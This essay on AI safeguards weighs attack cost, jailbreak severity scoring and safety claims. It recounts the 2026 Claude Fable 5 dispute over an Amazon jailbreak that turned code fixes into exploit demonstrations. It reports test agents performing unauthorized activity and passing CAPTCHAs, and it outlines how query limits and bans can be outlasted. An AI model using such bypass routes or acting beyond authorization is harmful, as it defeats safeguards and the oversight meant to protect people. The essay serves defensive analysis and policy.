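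CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of realistic agent tasks with planted injections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says it is much more secure than simpler defences, such as limiting the available tools or marking which text is untrusted.

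A clever attacker could still plant false information. If a web page gives the wrong price, a summary of the page will too. The attacker could also pick a false value that the policy permits, such as the address of the wrong colleague. The system also depends on people, who have to write the policies and may stop reading approval requests if there are too many. The interpreter is software and can have flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes its use of a restricted form of Python, in which an error can change what a program does next, and recommends a language designed for security.

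CaMeL does nothing against jailbreaks, because those come from the user, whose request it treats as trusted.

### Secrets and access limits

Intelligence does not help anyone guess a random key. If a server holds a 128-bit key chosen at random, every guess has the same 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, so no order of guessing is better than another. A clever attacker does have an advantage in guessing a password that a person made up, because it can try likely passwords first.

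A clever attacker can also avoid guessing. For one attack on the operating system FreeBSD, Mythos Preview needed a value with about 4.3 billion possibilities. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found a way to make the server disclose enough information to narrow it to a few guesses. The model also found errors in widely used cryptography software and ways to log in to web applications without the password or the second login code.

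Defenders can make credential theft less useful. A hardware security key never reveals its secret and responds only to the genuine website, so even a perfect imitation of the site collects nothing the attacker can reuse. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief can use it only until then. But an attacker who controls an employee's unlocked laptop can use the key while it is plugged in. An attacker can also persuade the employee to make a payment personally, and then every check of the employee's identity passes.

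Access limits reduce what a successful attacker gets. If a build server has no connection to the customer database, taking over the server doesn't expose the customers. AI developers can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so an attacker without access would have to steal the model, take over a customer's account or pose as a suitable customer before trying to jailbreak it. AI can help with all three. Restricted access also keeps out honest users, and it may not work for long, since Anthropic expected similar models to become widely available soon.

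### Removing dangerous knowledge

A jailbreak can extract only what a model knows or can work out, so a developer could limit what attackers can extract by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This would matter most for models with published weights, because users can remove their refusal training.

Leaving cyberattack material out of the training data may do little to stop a model from hacking, because hacking draws on general skill with software. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer can't remove those general skills without making the model much less useful.

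Removal may work better when the danger lies in specialized facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models to remove text related to biological threats. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That much retraining takes about 6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations. On a processor that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, it would take about 11.5 hours and cost around $35 at $3 an hour. Collecting the text is harder for an attacker than paying for the computation. An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

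Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had been through unlearning and retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other supposedly forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. The unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information in the weights rather than removing it.

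Even filtering data before training may protect less as models improve. A model that reasons better can work out more of the removed facts from the science that remains, and an agent with a search engine can look them up. Filtering protects most when the removed facts are hard to derive and hard to find elsewhere.

### Costs outside computation

Some parts of attack cost don't shrink just because the attacker thinks better. AI can still lower most of them in other ways.

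**Verified accounts.** An attacker banned from a service needs a new account and can't get one by reasoning alone. But agents have begun to pass the signup checks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six internet services during AISI's tests and got past four CAPTCHAs. Zafar and colleagues write that fraudsters can buy access to phone numbers in bulk and generate identity documents that pass automated checks.

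A deposit that users lose if they are banned is harder to fake. Under the ban policy assumed earlier, AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers would use up 3,300 accounts. A $100 deposit per account would add $330,000 to the cost of the attack, while customers who weren't banned would get their money back. A cleverer attacker could reduce this added cost only by triggering fewer bans. However, the deposit would exclude people who can't afford it, and honest customers banned by mistake would lose their money.

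A **query limit** restricts how much an attacker can learn, because each answer of "blocked" or "allowed" gives at most one bit of information. Suppose only one 100-token text gets past a classifier, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Identifying that text takes 100 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 1,660 bits, so an attacker that starts with no other information needs about 1,660 queries on average, however intelligent it is. AISI's attack on the same classifiers used 660,000 queries, about 400 times as many, so a better search might need far fewer. The minimum also falls if many texts work or if the attacker can practise on a similar model. A limit of a few thousand queries might therefore not stop a very capable attacker.

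An attacker has to act on systems the defender controls, and each action might lead to detection. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the defender detects it 64% of the time. A smarter attacker could lower that to 23% by using only five steps, or to 18% by still using 20 but making each look ordinary enough to cut its risk to 1%.

An alarm also has to come early enough. AISI's monitoring caught its agents' unauthorized activity, and staff stopped the tests within an hour, but some of the activity had begun up to three days earlier. MalwareTech recommends automatically disconnecting a machine at the first clear sign of password theft, since an attacker who needs only 29 minutes can easily finish before a committee decides how to respond.

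Defenders can also plant decoys, such as fake servers, to waste attackers' time and reveal their presence. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging a decoy by the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's. It has measured only the defender's side so far, so nobody knows whether decoys are worth the defender's effort. It also found that a decoy run by a reasoning model sometimes displayed the model's reasoning, which would show an attacker that it was a decoy.

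The physical work of making a weapon takes materials, equipment and time. A language model can reduce the number of failed attempts, but more computation does not speed up a chemical reaction. If each attempt at a laboratory procedure takes three weeks and succeeds 5% of the time, a person needs 60 weeks on average. Advice that raised the success rate to 30% would cut the average to 10 weeks, but the minimum would still be three weeks unless the AI found a quicker procedure.

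AI could also help an attacker find a supplier that is watched less closely, or trick a legitimate company into doing part of the work. Suppliers who check their customers therefore face the same problem as banks and software maintainers. A supplier that delivers only to laboratories it has inspected in person would be much harder to fool than one that relies on emailed documents.

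## How should a safety claim state the attacker it assumes?

A developer that calls a safeguard strong should say which attackers the claim assumes. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had a dispute over what Anthropic had claimed for Claude Fable 5, partly because they had no agreed way of stating which attackers such a claim assumes.

### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners who work on software security. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company calling these safeguards "robust enough for a general release". More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. However, Expert Insights'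 *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that AISI had made early progress towards one. It also cites Sally Vincent, of the security company Exabeam, warning that such claims describe a single moment.

Even for that moment, 1,000 hours of searching without success support only a modest lower bound. If every hour had the same chance of success, they would show with 95% confidence that a search takes at least 1,000 / ln 20 ≈ 330 hours on average. The chance was probably not constant, since AISI's testers were getting closer.

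Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower weakness. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic, in one case the model produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

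On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports the government's side from David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. Politico, as cited by the privacy association IAPP, reported that officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns.

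If officials applied "fix it or withdraw it" to every jailbreak, a developer could sell a model only while nobody knew a way around its safeguards. Anthropic objected that this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company had aimed only to make universal jailbreaks expensive and to keep other jailbreaks narrow. It had also begun storing customers' data for 30 days to help investigate any jailbreaks that succeeded.

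Anthropic also argued that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. It said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Moussouris denied that the technique was a bypass. She argued that defenders need AI to fix bugs and test the repairs, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Other security experts agreed. In an open letter reported by SC Media, they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, doubted that national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

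Anthropic and the government applied different standards. Anthropic judged Fable 5 by how hard it was to develop a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's finding didn't change that. For the government, one working example was enough, and this one seems to have taken little effort. Anthropic's standard is more realistic, since no developer is known to be able to meet the government's. But the difficulty of developing a universal jailbreak doesn't show that narrow ones are harmless, and the government was entitled to ask for evidence that they are.

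Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and that the model can still find the vulnerabilities.

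If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts, which is very few for an AI agent. Anthropic replies that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Moussouris complained in July about "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders.

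### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a way to score jailbreaks so that developers and governments could agree on which ones are serious. It is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The fuller draft from early July has four criteria. The last column of the table shows how the score on each criterion would probably change as publicly available AI tools improve.

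| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Effect of better public AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes even experts well beyond existing tools | Lower score, because existing tools can do more |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and tasks | Possibly higher, if agents can adapt the technique |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little human effort | Higher score, because agents can do the work |
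| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Higher score, because agents can search for it |

Anthropic adds up the four scores to place the jailbreak on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic is right that widely available models could do everything in the Amazon report, the report's finding would be rated CJS-0.

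The draft uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show why the date matters. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Ease of weaponization also depends on the date, but in the other direction. Under Anthropic's June text, the score depends on how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Suppose a technique needs 300 retries, each with careful rewording. This might take a person a week. With an agent to do the rewording, the person might spend ten minutes writing instructions and leave it running overnight. The technique would still score low if assessors counted retries, since it needs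 just as many, but it would now score high if they counted human effort.

The July draft partly resolves this by giving higher scores when "the model does more of the work" and the user needs less expertise. But two assessors could still disagree if one imagines a person typing prompts and the other imagines a person using an agent. They could avoid this by scoring both cases and recording which AI tools they assumed.

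In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system is modeled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in both CVSS and EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will soon exploit a flaw. EPSS estimates change daily as new evidence comes in, while a flaw's basic CVSS score normally stays the same. Ratings of ease of weaponization seem to need frequent updates, as in EPSS, because a new agent can change how easy a jailbreak is to weaponize overnight.

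A severity score is also more credible if outsiders can challenge it. Anthropic's programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is fairly open. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and may publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for findings or cover chemical or biological weapons.

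### From attack cost to risk

Severity scores rank individual jailbreaks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect overall. The developer can address this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues in this general way that the company's safeguards against weapons misuse meet its own standard.

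*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could quantify such an argument. Red-teamers measure the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and the developer uses that figure to model how many would-be attackers the effort would deter. If someone later finds a quicker jailbreak, the developer can update the estimate and respond.

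A simplified version of the calculation is

incidents per year = people who try × share who don't give up × chance that they then cause harm.

A fuller one would subtract the harm that the same people would have caused without the model.

The time an attack takes a person depends heavily on whether they have an agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing on a single attempt when attackers seek help with chemical weapons. If attempts are independent and an attacker needs answers to 20 questions, the attack takes about 20 / 0.014 ≈ 1,430 attempts. At five minutes each, a person would need 119 hours. With an agent, the person might spend two hours on set-up and, at ten cents an attempt, about $143.

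Suppose also that 1,000 people try each year, that the share still trying after t hours is e^(−t/20), and that 1% of those who get all the answers go on to cause harm.

| Attacker | Person's time | People who don't give up | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writing prompts | 119 hours | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| A person with an agent | 2 hours | 905 | 9 |
| A person with an agent, where accounts are hard to replace | 142 hours | 0.8 | 0.008 |

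The first two rows have the same safeguard, but cutting the attacker's time by a factor of 60 raises the estimated risk by a factor of about 350, because in this model nearly everyone gives up long before 119 hours. In the third row, the developer closes an account after ten failed attempts, and opening a new one takes an hour that the person can't delegate. The attacker then needs about 140 accounts, and the agent's advantage disappears. If an agent could open the accounts too, the risk would return to the level in the second row.

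Only the 1.4% was measured, and the other figures are assumptions. But together they show how a safety case that is sound for attackers without agents could be wrong by a factor of several hundred once the same attackers have agents.

Anthropic has evidence that human testing is no longer the hardest test available. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October with an automated system, after a comparison with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but if it is right, a safety claim about those classifiers that rests only on bounty hours assumes a weaker attacker than one that already exists.

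### How cryptographers state strength

Cryptographers have had decades to develop a better form of claim. NIST rates systems in bits of strength, where a strength of 112 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^112 steps. Its key-management guidance from 2020 gives RSA keys these ratings:

| RSA key | Strength | Use for new signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 80 bits | Not allowed after 2013 |
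| 2048 bits | 112 bits | Allowed until the end of 2030 |
| 3072 bits | 128 bits | Allowed after 2030 |

These ratings apply to attacks by ordinary computers. Because of quantum computers, a 2024 NIST draft would end the use of RSA for signatures after 2035, whatever the key length.

Cryptographers also specify what the attacker may do. When NIST invited proposals for post-quantum schemes in 2016, it told designers of general-purpose encryption to assume that an attacker could see the decryptions of up to 2^64 messages it chose. For signatures, the attacker could obtain up to 2^64 signatures on messages it chose. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, or about 2^19. A cryptographer would consider a cipher broken if it failed after so few queries. If a classifier is safe only because its developer bans accounts before they can make that many queries, the safety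 claim should mention the bans.

The dates have worked well for RSA. When NIST stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures, the public factoring record was 768 bits. Nearly 13 years later, with help from AI agents, the record was only 896 bits. Anyone who followed the schedule had stopped signing with 1024-bit keys long before AI made them easier to attack.

NIST could set dates so far ahead because it could predict roughly how fast computers would improve. Nobody could have used that forecast to predict a new method such as the attack on HAWK, so cryptographers need to respond to new attacks as well as follow scheduled dates. Developers of AI safeguards will probably need to respond to new attacks much more often.

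### What a claim about a safeguard could contain

Anthropic's statement of 12 June listed the kinds of tester who had attacked Fable 5 and gave their total time as thousands of hours. It did not give the amount of computation, the number of queries or the AI tools they used. The table shows how a developer might state a fuller claim about a biology classifier, using invented details.

| Part of the claim | Example |
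|---|---|
| What counts as failure | One technique draws detailed answers to at least 8 of 10 test questions |
| Attacker | An agent running the best publicly available model, with a library of published jailbreaks and one experienced red-teamer to supervise it |
| Limits | $50,000 of computation, 500,000 queries and four weeks per run |
| Access | Answers only, with no view of the classifier's decisions; accounts exempt from bans |
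| Result | No failure in three runs |
| Date | Tests finished on 1 December 2026; claim expires on 1 March 2027 |
| Earlier retest | A better attacking model becomes public, someone reports a universal jailbreak of a similar system, or the developer changes the model or classifier |

The expiry date can come from the race between attack and defence described earlier. Suppose the measured cost of an attack is C, the lowest acceptable cost is C_min, and AI divides the cost by a each year while the safeguard stays the same. The claim then holds for

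t = log(C / C_min) / log(a)

years. If the cost is $100,000 and the minimum is $10,000, the claim lasts a year when a = 10 and six months when a = 100. Since a is so uncertain, a cautious developer would assume a high value and retest early.

Claims from different companies would be easier to compare if they assumed the same attacker. OpenAI's GPT-Red could serve as that attacker, but outsiders have no access to it and couldn't repeat the tests. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer because it tests every model under identical conditions. A developer may have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how many flags close an account. Anthropic's 2025 report is a precedent. The company left information that could help attackers out of the public version and keeps a fuller one.

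### False precision

Such figures would look far more exact than they are. Estimates for the same kind of classifier already range from $330 of queries to about $400,000 of people's time. The invented claim above has this problem too, because "no failure in three runs" is weak evidence. Even if each attack had a 63% chance of success, three in a row would fail about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10% would take 29 failed attacks in a row and cost about $1.5 million in computation. Large developers can afford that, but smaller ones may not be able to.

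A published standard can also mislead people who rely on it. A developer could train its classifier against the standard attacker until it passed, and the classifier might still fail against a different one. An official who read that an attack would cost "$100,000" might take the figure for a guarantee.

A safety claim could specify defences instead of attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* comes with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists only of defences that some developers already use. Checking whether a company has these defences doesn't require an uncertain estimate of attack cost. But a company could still comply in full after better attackers had made the defences much less useful.

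Rough figures seem better than none if developers give them as ranges and describe the test. HAWK's published strength was far too high, but its designers had stated it along with an attack model, so Anthropic could show exactly what had failed. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks. If Anthropic and the government had agreed in advance that a narrow jailbreak counts as a failure only when it gives attackers more than public tools do, they could have tested the Amazon technique against GPT-5.5 and the other public models before the government imposed export controls.
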